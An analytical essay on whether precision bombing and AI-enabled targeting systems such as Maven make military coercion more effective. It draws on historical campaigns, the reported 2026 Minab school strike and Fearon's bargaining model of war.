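The 1991 Gulf War established the reputation of guided bombs. Laser-guided weapons made up 4.3 percent of the munitions but did 75 percent of the damage to Iraqi forces and infrastructure, according to Air Force Magazine (2000). But GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the campaign did not support the claim that one bomb could destroy one target. On average, the coalition dropped 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided bombs on each target it destroyed. Crews called off one in three laser-guided attacks because of cloud, smoke and dust.

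Whether the bombing coerced Iraq depends on what the coalition wanted. Byman and Waxman point out that Iraq was willing to leave Kuwait by the end of the air campaign, so the bombing succeeded if the aim was only to get Iraq out. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein calls it a failure because the coalition wanted Iraq to withdraw without a ground war and had to fight one.

The hunt for Iraq's mobile missile launchers was a separate test, perhaps the one most relevant to AI targeting. Iraq fired about 90 modified Scud missiles, many of them at Israel, hoping to draw it into the war and split the Arab states from the coalition. Aircraft patrolled the launch areas at night, and crews reported destroying about 80 launchers. An early Air Force account on the PBS website describes the F-15E as unusually effective at finding launchers with the help of a radar aircraft and destroying them.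 The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a later study commissioned by the Air Force, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one launcher. Most of the targets seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles that looked like launchers on a night sensor.

The bombs were accurate, but the crews aimed them at the wrong targets. Markham and Schmitt define precision to include locating and identifying the target and checking the effect, as well as hitting the aim point. In Afghanistan, American aircraft twice struck Red Cross warehouses with weapons that landed exactly where the crews had aimed them. By 2007 Watts considered accuracy largely solved for most targets, but saw getting timely information about mobile or fleeting ones as a remaining difficulty. AI targeting is meant to address that difficulty.

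The hunt may still have helped, even though U.S. aircraft apparently destroyed few launchers or none. Iraq fired fewer missiles after the first ten days or so, perhaps because its crews had to hide more. Israel stayed out of the war, which gave the United States much of the political result it needed, though diplomacy and Patriot missile batteries also contributed.

### Paralysis, or hammer and anvil

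People drew two very different lessons from the Gulf War. David Deptula, a US Air Force officer who helped plan the air campaign, became a leading advocate of effects-based operations, which means choosing targets for the effect of hitting them rather than the amount of damage. Planners had wanted to flatten each Iraqi air defence control centre with many bombs. Deptula reasoned that a few would stop a centre working, and sent the spare aircraft elsewhere. By his count, the coalition attacked more than 150 targets in the first day, more than the US Eighth Air Force attacked in 1942 and 1943 combined. He argued that if an air force can hit a state's leadership, communications, power and transport at the same time, the state can't repair or adapt, and a few strikes can paralyse it.

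Pape concluded nearly the opposite. He argued that precision did little for attacks on leaders and economies, because large numbers of unguided bombs could already destroy power stations and ministries. If destroying them made governments concede, earlier bombing should have led to concessions. He thought precision helped more against tanks, trucks, command posts and small bridges, which guided bombs can destroy and thousands of unguided bombs rarely could.

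An army can still protect itself from air attack by scattering and hiding, so air power needs ground forces. Pape (2004), in *The True Worth of Air Power*, argues that the new weapons make it easier to strike enemy forces only when ground troops keep them in place, a combination he calls "hammer and anvil". If the enemy masses its troops to stop a ground advance, aircraft destroy them, and if it disperses, the ground force defeats the scattered units one by one. By his figures, bombing in 1991 killed over 30,000 Iraqi troops, led another 100,000 to desert, and destroyed 2,500 pieces of heavy equipment, so Iraq could neither hold its front nor move its reserves.

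Deptula's supporters fairly reply that nobody could attack a whole state at once before 1991, so earlier failures are weak evidence about simultaneous attack. A reply to Pape in War on the Rocks adds that focusing too much on the battlefield wastes what precision can do in strategic attack, and that opponents have studied how the United States fought in 1991. But the air defence example supports less than it seems to. A control centre is part of a machine, and planners could soon tell whether it had stopped working, but coercion also requires a government to decide to give in, even after it has lost its telephones.

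### Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq

According to testimony in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the precision of the 1995 bombing in Bosnia had an immediate effect on the peace talks. Aircraft hit Bosnian Serb command posts, military units and supply bridges, but did not bomb Belgrade. Meanwhile, 100,000 Croat and Bosnian Muslim troops were attacking a Bosnian Serb army of 50,000. For Pape, this was the first time that American precision air power and local ground forces had worked together as hammer and anvil. It was also coercion, since the Serbs accepted terms while they could still fight. The terms were bearable, however, because they left the Bosnian Serbs about half the country.

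Kosovo is the hardest case for Pape, because NATO had no army on the ground. On 24 March 1999 NATO began bombing Serbia to make President Slobodan Milosevic stop attacking Kosovo's ethnic Albanians. Political leaders expected him to give in quickly and publicly ruled out ground troops. NATO struck about 51 targets in the first three days. Serbian forces then sped up their operations, and by late spring they had driven 800,000 to a million people from their homes. Pape's newsletter article *From Kosovo to Iran* calls the mistake the "smart bomb trap", in which leaders assume that controlling where bombs land lets them control what the opponent does next.

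NATO widened its target list to factories, bridges, state television and, on 24 May, the national power grid. Milosevic gave way on 9 June. Byman and Waxman largely rule out damage to Serbian forces in Kosovo as the reason. Serbia needed only lightly armed troops to empty villages, and those troops could hide. Many NATO commanders later concluded that the Serbian army there could have held out for a long time. Byman and Waxman give more weight to the bombing of Serbia itself, the threat of invasion, and Russia's refusal to help. The first strikes brought crowds onto the streets in support of Milosevic, but desertions later rose, and he had to put several of his top generals under house arrest.

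Pape thinks the threat of invasion was decisive. NATO deployed over 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders and widened supply roads in Albania. The day before Milosevic gave way, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin met him and then said publicly that NATO had a plan for a ground operation if the peace plan failed. But Germany and France openly opposed an invasion. Trimble, a US Air Force officer, argues in The Strategy Bridge's *Positive Objectives, Maximum Leverage* that the escalated bombing gave NATO its leverage by destroying assets that Milosevic and his rich supporters valued. He also counts the threat of invasion as a factor.

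The timing does not settle the argument, because the attacks on the power grid and the talk of invasion both came in the last few weeks. Precision may have mattered most by helping to hold NATO together. The alliance lost no one in combat and killed about 500 civilians, which is few by historical standards. This made it harder for Milosevic to split its members and outlast them, as he might have done if the bombing had been bloodier. If this is right, guided bombs helped coercion in Kosovo by making force politically easier to sustain until other pressures could work.

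The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq tested Deptula's view most directly. In October 2001 the United States spent a month bombing the command sites of the Taliban's senior leaders but failed to kill its leader, Mullah Omar. In November, special forces began directing strikes to support the Northern Alliance, an Afghan force fighting some 25,000 Taliban troops in the north, and the Taliban front lines collapsed within days. In March 2003 the United States opened its invasion of Iraq with three days of "shock and awe" bombing, based on a 1990s idea that overwhelming strikes could stun a government into surrender, but the Iraqi government did not surrender. Aircraft then attacked the army units blocking the roads to Baghdad, and most Iraqi troops, caught between the bombs and the advancing tanks, abandoned their positions.

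These wars support Pape's view of where precision works best, but they were mostly brute force, so they are weak evidence about winning concessions. Defenders of shock and awe can also argue that planners never fully tried it, since they spared much of the electricity network because they expected to need it after the war. The two wars with Iraq offer a better comparison. The coalition used about 17,200 guided weapons in 43 days in 1991 and about 17,800 in 30 days in 2003. Saddam offered to give up Kuwait during the first attack but conceded nothing during the second, because the demand was then for his own removal.

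Opponents also learned from these defeats. Watts observed in 2007 that American superiority in guided weapons had left adversaries with two main options, getting nuclear weapons or fighting as insurgents and terrorists. The Iraqi army had thousands of tanks and trucks to target in 2003, but the insurgents who followed it hid among civilians. A bomb that could land within 20 feet of its aim point was little use against them until someone had found them.

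## What does AI change in finding and striking targets?

Guided bombs gave armed forces more accuracy than they could use, because people still had to find the targets. AI-enabled targeting mainly reduces the time analysts spend gathering data. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven. He recalls that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

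Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to use computers to search drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Military staffs can now plan, order and review a strike in Palantir's Maven Smart System without changing programs. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it has since reached roughly 80,000.

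### Where the software works and where people decide

The kill chain starts with collecting information. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places. Maven puts the data on one map, so an analyst who sees a possible missile launcher on video can check whether radar or radio signals come from the same spot.

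Computer-vision models then search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. There are too many images to search by hand. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Analysts confirm or reject what the models mark, which is the first decision people make in the process.

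According to the Arms Control Association, commanders can then ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and the system ranks the entries by strategic importance. The commander picks the criteria, and the ranking can only be as accurate as the target labels it relies on. Public descriptions of Maven include no feature that estimates whether losing a target would make a government concede.

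For each target, the system proposes aircraft or other weapons that could reach it and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. It can also suggest munitions. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists estimating civilian harm among the tasks that AI tools in Maven may assist. A person selects an option and orders the strike.

Maven has used language models since late 2024. Staff can ask them questions in ordinary English, and the models summarise documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and draft alternative plans for a commander to choose from. Maven has used Anthropic's Claude for this work. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. The Pentagon decided to replace Claude in 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons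 and mass domestic surveillance.

After a strike, the system can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. The chain then starts again.

Formally, people validate the detections, choose among the options and approve every strike. RUSI notes that it is unclear how carefully they did so against Iran. Human approval can mean that an officer opens the imagery and looks for reasons to reject the strike, or only that the officer clicks through a list.

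### How large is the gain?

CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours, a tenfold increase over what was possible before. That would put the old limit at about 100 targets a day. But by Deptula's count, the coalition attacked more than 150 targets on the first day of the 1991 Gulf War, so the first day in 2026 was about seven times as large. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is even harder to reconcile with a limit of 100 targets a day. The coalition used about 17,800 guided weapons in 30 days, or nearly 600 a day, which would be about six per target at that limit.

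The tenfold figure makes more sense as a measure of how fast staffs can process targets. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the Pentagon's satellite analysis, told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and language models make it five times faster again. Rudaw, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven went from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000 once it included language models. A hundred times ten times five is 5,000, so the two accounts may well rest on the same estimate. Neither is a count of strikes. Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) attributes a much higher claim, 1,000 targets an hour, to Central Command. These numbers are rough, and the public cannot check them.

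The opening days of a campaign are also a poor test of the software, because staffs prepare for them long in advance. Planners had months in 1991. In 2026, fixed sites probably came from a list that the United States had compiled over decades, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

According to Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, preparing a thousand targets took 600 to 1,200 times as much labour in 2003 as in 2026. That is a drop from about 50–100 working hours per target to about five minutes.

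Sankar's figure is hard to reconcile with Cukor's. If analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data, software that gathered it instantly would make them about 33 times faster, but they would still need an hour and a half to three hours of thought per target. If a target now takes five minutes, either the software has also taken over most of the analysis or people are doing much less of it. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but that seems unlikely if Sankar's number is accurate. Cukor was speaking loosely, and Sankar sells the product, so the true speedup may be much smaller.

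A better comparison comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Nobody in an exercise hides from the sensors as hard as an enemy would. The smaller staff also only matched the larger one's performance, so the attacker needs fewer people but puts no extra coercive pressure on the opponent.

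AI also made flying safer. The head of Air Force special operations said it cut the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). Crews that learn of a missile battery half an hour late may already have flown past it, so this may be the gain that matters most to them.

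| Claimed gain | Who reports it | Ratio | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets struck on the first day | CSIS | 10 | Strikes, against an earlier limit that past wars exceeded |
| 5,000 targets a day, up from under 100 | Rudaw, citing the Washington Post | Over 50 | Targets the system can process |
| 20 staff doing the work of 2,000 | CSIS, quoting an assessment | 100 | Staff needed for equal output in an exercise |
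| One person for two weeks in place of 50–100 for six months | Palantir's technology chief | 600–1,200 | Labour to prepare 1,000 targets |
| Threat warnings in 2–3 seconds, down from 20–30 minutes | The Washington Institute | 400–900 | Time to pass intelligence to a cockpit |

### Fast plans and uncertain labels

Controlled trials are better evidence of quality than wartime figures. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which software and human battle managers drew up courses of action for the same problems. In the third experiment, by the Air Force's account, software worked up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods, and 97 percent of the best program's plans were viable. People working without the software took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable.

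The comparison slightly favors the software because it sets the best program against ordinary human performance. After an earlier round, a general involved in the work said that the software was much faster but that not all of its plans would have worked. Even so, cutting the share of unworkable plans from 52 percent to 3 percent is a real improvement. The program also saves about 17 minutes per problem, which matters a great deal against a launcher about to move but hardly at all against a factory. A plan counted as viable if it would put the right weapon on the target. The experiments didn't test whether hitting the target would achieve anything.

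Recognising targets is harder than matching weapons to them. Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, and under 30 percent for Maven in snow. The models have probably improved since then, but few public figures show by how much.

Low accuracy causes more trouble when real targets are rare. Suppose software scans 100,000 vehicles, of which 1,000 are missile launchers. It finds 60 percent of the launchers, and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else:

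- launchers flagged: 0.60 × 1,000 = 600
- other vehicles flagged: 0.01 × 99,000 = 990

The software wrongly flags only 1 percent of harmless vehicles, but more than six in ten of the vehicles it flags are harmless. If reviewers reject 95 percent of these false alarms and keep all the real launchers, about 8 percent of the approved targets are mistakes. If they hurry and reject only 80 percent, about a quarter are. In the 1991 hunt for Iraq's missile launchers, crews using a night sensor seem to have mistaken harmless vehicles for launchers themselves.

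Reviewers do spend less time on each target. In the same Bloomberg report, a targeting officer said that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which cuts the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. That saving is trivial compared with the hours spent preparing a target, but it shortens the one step that exists to catch errors. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it "automation bias". Nilza Amaral of Chatham House warned during the war that approval could become "a mere formality".

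### When targets stop being the bottleneck

Targeting can go no faster than its slowest step. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If Maven really could process 5,000 a day, it could have produced the whole campaign's list in under three days, and doubling its capacity to 10,000 a day would not have increased the number of strikes.

Prepared targets complicate this. A campaign can strike no more than

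stock of prepared targets + (new targets per day × days)

and no more than its aircraft and weapons allow. Suppose a force starts with 3,000 prepared targets and can strike 340 a day. If its staff adds 100 targets a day, as they reportedly did before AI, the list runs out on the thirteenth day, and after 38 days the force has struck 6,800 targets. With 5,000 new targets a day the list never runs out, and the total is about 13,000. The stock of 3,000 is invented, but the lesson doesn't depend on it. A fiftyfold increase in one step nearly doubles the number of strikes, and it does so in the later weeks of the war, after the prepared list is gone. If the stock had been 10,000, the prepared list would have lasted all 38 days and the software would have added no strikes at all.

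Weapons and aircraft are the obvious remaining limits. Pigman (2026), citing CSIS, reports in *AI at war* that the campaign settled after three weeks into a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day, well below its opening pace. Some of that drop was inevitable because ships that have fired their cruise missiles normally have to return to port for more. At one or two weapons per target, the later pace would take 300 to 1,000 weapons a day, a range that includes the nearly 600 guided weapons a day that the 2003 coalition used without AI. The forces were different, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that weapons delivery has not sped up as much as target processing.

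A campaign may also run out of valuable targets, since a country has only so many missile batteries and headquarters. Command, air defence and industrial sites make up a little over a third of the total in the White House count. Software that can fill a list of any length will keep adding targets after the valuable ones are gone, and a staff that measures itself by strikes per day has little reason to stop. The Lieber Institute article similarly argues that AI produces more targets but not necessarily more accurate targeting. The extra strikes also inflict damage that Schelling thought works best for coercion when held in reserve.

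Damage assessment is the remaining limit, and the least technical one. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, describes three stages. The first two establish basic facts such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, use all the available intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Software can speed up the first two, but the third requires judgement and leaders who want to know the answer. In 2025 a third-stage review found that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, contrary to President Trump's claim. The finding angered the White House, and the agency's director later lost his job.

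Without that third stage, a fast kill chain can repeat mistakes made in the Vietnam War. Igloo White's controllers counted trucks as destroyed when nobody had seen them burn, and the hamlet scores led to more bombing of places that bombing had already made worse. A system that turns damage reports into new target lists within minutes will carry any error in those reports into the next day's strikes.

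### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials first reported at least 168 deaths, and many articles still give figures of 170 to 175, but the local prosecutor lowered the toll to 156 in April. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. A UN fact-finding mission reached the same two figures. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators say the strike would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

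The missiles hit the building that officers had aimed them at, but the mistake was in the data and was years old. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's study of satellite images, which found that a wall separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016. According to Just Security, the building also gained three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt, and the school had had an online presence for years.

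An American analyst noticed the change in 2019. The analyst recorded it in a tool not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to Los Angeles Times reporting relayed by The Decoder. Officials reportedly relied on seven-year-old imagery. Staff kept revalidating the building as a military target, according to a letter from Senator Kaine's office.

Early accounts said AI was not to blame. US officials told The New York Times in March that the likely cause was human error, not new technology. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, said the same. He argued that AI would probably have caught the mistake, since even an internet search turned up the school. Reviewers normally recheck such targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear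 whether anyone did.

Later reporting attributes a larger role to the software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it in its recommended sites for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site. 3WV reports that the Pentagon had cut the offices that do such work from more than 200 people to fewer than 40 the year before.

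CNN's sources describe another failure. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the platform on which staff develop targets had alerts about out-of-date intelligence. Cohen writes that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike.

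These accounts are compatible. People put the wrong label in the database and left it there, Maven reportedly passed it on to a strike list, and commanders approved the list despite a warning that its data were old. A staff without AI could have struck the same building from the same database, and analysts who had years to notice the error revalidated it, so AI alone is not to blame. But the software did not correct the label, and the hurry removed the last chance for a person to do so. The Pentagon had not published its investigator's April findings by late October, so the reports of Maven's role rest on anonymous sources.

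Lack of staff is a poor excuse for not checking targets more carefully. An extra hour of checking for each of the first day's thousand targets would have taken 125 people one eight-hour shift, a small part of the labour Maven is supposed to save. Commanders could have used some of that saved labour for verification but chose to speed up targeting instead.

Faster targeting also increases the harm from outdated records, because more strikes take place before analysts discover the first mistake. In the Minab case, the first two stages of damage assessment were complete within a week. If assessment takes a week and 2 percent of the entries on a target list are out of date, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will make 14 such mistakes before the first assessment comes back, while a force that strikes 500 a day will make 70. A second reviewer who consults the same database won't catch these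 mistakes, because the record itself is wrong.

Nobody outside the military knows the error rate for the Iran campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told the Senate that Minab was the only civilian casualty incident he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes, the Miami Herald reported. Investigations by news organisations and human rights groups contradict that. The Lieber Institute article cites reports of about 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran. Minab would account for less than a tenth of them, though some of the others must be due to Israeli strikes. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third-stage review of the Minab strike. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace it.

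## What should happen to bargaining when force gets cheaper?

War costs both sides lives and money, whoever wins. In principle, they could avoid those losses by agreeing to roughly the division that fighting would have produced. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) builds the standard model of bargaining under threat on this observation. The model has a separate term for each side's costs, so it can show what should happen when AI-enabled targeting makes fighting cheaper for one of them.

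### A demand and a refusal

Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 to each, such as a territory they could divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins all of it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A c and B k, so war is worth p − c to A and 1 − p − k to B.

Suppose A's probability of winning a war, p, is 0.6 and each side's cost of fighting is 0.2. War is worth 0.4 to A and 0.2 to B, so both would prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.8 of the territory. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It exists whenever war costs something, the two sides can divide the prize, and neither likes gambling.

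Costs are measured relative to the stakes, so a cost of 0.2 means that fighting costs A a fifth of what the whole territory is worth to it. A state that cares a great deal about the issue therefore has a low c even if it expects heavy casualties. Strong resolve and cheap weapons both lower c, and the model does not distinguish between them.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments still fight. One is that each government knows its own willingness to fight better than its opponent does, and has reasons to mislead the opponent about it. The other is that a government may be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

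To see how hidden information leads to war, suppose that B's cost k could be anything from 0 to C, with every value equally likely, and that only B knows it. A makes one demand, for a share p + d. B keeps 1 − p − d if it accepts and expects 1 − p − k if it fights, so it refuses when k is less than d. The chance of that is d/C. A's expected payoff is

(1 − d/C) × (p + d) + (d/C) × (p − c) = p + d − d(d + c)/C

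A bigger d brings A more if B accepts but makes a refusal more likely. The payoff peaks where its slope, 1 − (2d + c)/C, is zero. That gives

d = (C − c)/2

chance of war = d/C = (1 − c/C)/2

With p at 0.6, C at 0.4 and c at 0.2, A demands 0.70 and the chance of war is 25 percent. If c falls to 0.04, A demands 0.78 and the chance of war rises to 45 percent, because refusal now hurts A less. Even if fighting cost A nothing, the chance of war would rise only to 50 percent, because A would still rather have p + d without a war than p with one.

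Cheaper force raises A's expected payoff from 0.625 to 0.681 and lowers B's from about 0.31 to 0.26. But B grants the demand 55 percent of the time, down from 75 percent. If A had kept asking for 0.70, B would have accepted exactly as often as before, because c does not affect B's decision. A fair test of coercion compares similar demands, and by that test cheaper force alone does not improve coercion.

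Assuming that B's costs are evenly spread simplifies the algebra, but the result doesn't depend on that assumption. Fearon proves that, for a wide range of distributions, some risk of war remains whenever A's cost is low enough.

B could avoid the war by telling A how much it is willing to bear, if A believed it. But every B, tough or not, wants A to demand less, so it has a reason to claim to be tough. Fearon's example is July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

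### Which quantity does AI change?

Besides affecting A's cost, AI could raise A's chance of winning, add to the damage B expects, or change how much A knows about B. The table shows the result for each case from the same starting point. Its last column shows how often B would accept an unchanged demand of 0.70.

| What changes | A's best demand | Chance of war | B accepts a demand of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
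| Nothing (p = 0.6, c = 0.2, B's cost 0 to 0.4) | 0.70 | 25% | 75% |
| A's cost falls to 0.04 | 0.78 | 45% | 75% |
| A's chance of winning rises to 0.7 | 0.80 | 25% | 100% |
| Strikes surely add 0.1 to B's cost (0.1 to 0.5) | 0.75 | 12.5% | 100% |
| Strikes surely add 0.1 and A's cost falls to 0.04 | 0.83 | 32.5% | 100% |
| Strikes add 0.1 on average but by an uncertain amount (0 to 0.6) | 0.80 | 33% | 83% |
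| A's uncertainty about B halves (0.1 to 0.3) | 0.70 | 0% | 100% |

When A is more likely to win a war, B is more willing to accept any given demand. A therefore demands more, and the two effects cancel, so the chance of war stays at 25 percent. An attacker whose software helped it defeat armies would gain larger concessions but fight just as often.

Damage that B is sure to suffer makes war less likely. If strikes add a certain amount s to whatever B would have paid anyway, the chance of war becomes

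(1 − (c + s)/C)/2

so war becomes more likely if AI cuts A's cost by more than it adds to B's. In the fifth row, A's cost falls by 0.16 and B's rises by 0.1, and the chance of war goes up from 25 to 32.5 percent. If B's cost had also risen by 0.16, the chance would have stayed at 25 percent, and A could have demanded 0.86.

Damage of uncertain size has the opposite effect, because A no longer knows how much it can demand before B fights. B's average cost is 0.3 in both the fourth and sixth rows, but the chance of war is 12.5 percent in the fourth and 33 percent in the sixth. Faster strikes may well belong in the sixth row, because a government that can hide its launchers and disperse its staff may lose much less than the attacker expects, and the attacker can't easily tell how much the damage matters to that government's decision-makers.

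The last row shows the best thing AI could do for coercion. If A knew B's resolve more precisely, it could demand the most B would accept, and with these numbers there would be no war. But Maven finds vehicles, radars and buildings, and a launcher's location is little help in estimating how long a cabinet will hold out. Language models that sift intercepted messages might one day help estimate resolve, but public descriptions of Maven mention no such use.

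A fall in c from 0.2 to 0.04 is also far larger than AI has plausibly achieved. AI has mainly cut staff time, which is a small part of the cost of a war. If AI lowered c from 0.2 to 0.19, the chance of war would rise only from 25 to about 26 percent. In the model, a lower c clearly makes war more likely, but the size of the increase depends on how much of a war's cost software can remove.

### What the model leaves out

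In Fearon's model, A seizes the share it wants and leaves B to decide whether to fight over it. An attacker that threatens to bomb must instead decide whether to act after a refusal, and it may prefer to back down. Suppose A already holds half of the prize. At a cost of 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to A, less than the 0.5 it has. B knows this and refuses every demand. At a cost of 0.04, war is worth 0.56, so A's threat is credible.

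This is the best argument that cheaper force helps coercion. Some demands that used to fail every time would now succeed 55 percent of the time. But A would not have gone to war over them before, and now there would be a 45 percent chance that it does.

The model also assumes that both sides agree on p. Fearon gives an example in which they did not. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and its own reformed army, but could not reveal what it knew without giving away its advantage. Targeting software has the same drawback in bargaining. An opponent can count aircraft carriers, but it can't tell how good the software is until someone uses it, and an attacker that explains how it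 finds launchers helps the opponent hide them.

Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objects to treating p, the probability of winning, as fixed, because governments can raise it during a crisis by moving forces. They pay for those moves whether or not a war follows. In his model, a state can bluff with a military build-up, and peace may require larger forces than war does. An attacker using AI could similarly spend the savings on more pressure or keep them.

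The model has other gaps. It treats a refusal as the start of a war that one side wins outright, but governments often concede part of a demand after some weeks of bombing. If faster strikes showed B sooner that it was losing, it might give in sooner. The model also treats each state as one decision-maker who bears all the costs, so it can't predict how leaders respond when staff bring them a cheaper option. In *Weird Birds* (2026), a working paper, a former Obama administration official recalls that proposing a drone was much less controversial than proposing other forces. The model also gives odds across many disputes, not a forecast for any particular one. *War Is in the Error Term* compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

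### Do cheap threats look weak?

In the model, B knows c, but a real government has to guess how much the attacker will bear, and it learns mainly from what the attacker does. An action is informative only if a less determined state would have been reluctant to take it.

Suppose B thinks the attacker is equally likely to be determined or half-hearted. A determined attacker always carries out its threat to bomb and keeps going until it wins, while a half-hearted one leaves if a few weeks of bombing don't work. If bombing is expensive, perhaps only one in five half-hearted attackers would start, so the first bombs raise B's estimate of the chance that the attacker is determined from 50 to 83 percent. If bombing is so cheap that every half-hearted attacker starts too, B learns nothing from the first bombs and its estimate stays at 50 percent.

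In *Cheap Threats*, Pfundstein Chamberlain uses this logic to explain why weak states so often defy the United States. American governments have made force cheaper to use by relying on a volunteer army, contractors, air power, drones, allies and borrowed money. Targets believe the United States will bomb them, but because starting is so easy, they doubt it will persist once limited force has failed. Her doctoral thesis, *Credibility is Not Enough*, formalizes the argument in a model where determined and half-hearted superpowers behave alike early in a crisis.

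In *It is Time to Drive a Stake into the Heart*, Pfundstein Chamberlain (2016) examines every crisis between 1945 and 2007 in which the United States threatened force to change a target's behavior. She reports that the United States always carried out these threats when the target refused, yet targets conceded in 55 percent of the crises during the Cold War and in only 25 percent afterwards. Records captured in Iraq and interrogations of Saddam Hussein show that in 2003 he expected an attack but doubted that the Americans had the resolve to overthrow him.

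Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of the book, is sceptical of these numbers. They rest on 19 threats, eleven during the Cold War and eight after it, and a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in five. Sechser also disputes three of the Cold War successes:

- In 1953 the United States supposedly threatened China with nuclear weapons to end the Korean War, but there is no evidence that the threat ever reached Beijing.
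- In 1970 American ships moved to the Mediterranean when Syria invaded Jordan. They were there to deter the Soviet Union, and Jordanian resistance and mechanical breakdowns stopped the Syrian tanks.
- The bombing of Hanoi in December 1972 led to an agreement almost identical to one that North Vietnam had accepted three months earlier.

Without these three, the Cold War rate falls to 27 percent and the difference disappears. The first objection also weakens Pape's count of successful air coercion, which includes Korea in 1953 among its four nuclear successes.

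Even if the fall from 55 to 25 percent were real, it would not show that cheap threats signal weak resolve. Fearon's model predicts that threats will succeed less often when force gets cheaper because A demands more, even though B does not doubt A's resolve. Sechser cites other scholars who think powerful states fail because their demands are too large. Selection effects further complicate the comparison, since governments choose which threats to make.

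Sechser's other objection is that if force really were cheap for the United States, its opponents would have no reason to expect it to give up. He concludes that force is still too expensive where it matters, and cites Libya in 2011. President Obama had publicly ruled out American ground troops, so Muammar Gaddafi could see that NATO would not fight a long ground war. Efforts to protect soldiers and limit costs may therefore reveal how little a government is willing to bear.

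This account seems more convincing. AI targeting software makes air strikes cheaper, but they were already the cheap part of American warfare. It does little to reduce the cost of occupying a country, which is the cost Saddam and Gaddafi doubted the United States would accept.

### What happens when states send aircraft

In a broader test, *Flying to Fail*, Post (2019) collected data on 210 attempts at compellence and separated shows of force by air, sea and land. Threats backed by aerial shows of force succeeded less often than those backed by the alternatives. She argues that aircraft might suggest weak resolve because using them means fewer deaths and less expense, commits a leader less politically, carries less risk of a clash, and does little to change the balance of power.

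This result may instead arise because states that care less about an issue choose to send aircraft, as Allen and Martinez Machain found for air-only campaigns, and targets correctly judge how much they care. If so, an attacker couldn't improve its chances just by switching to ships.

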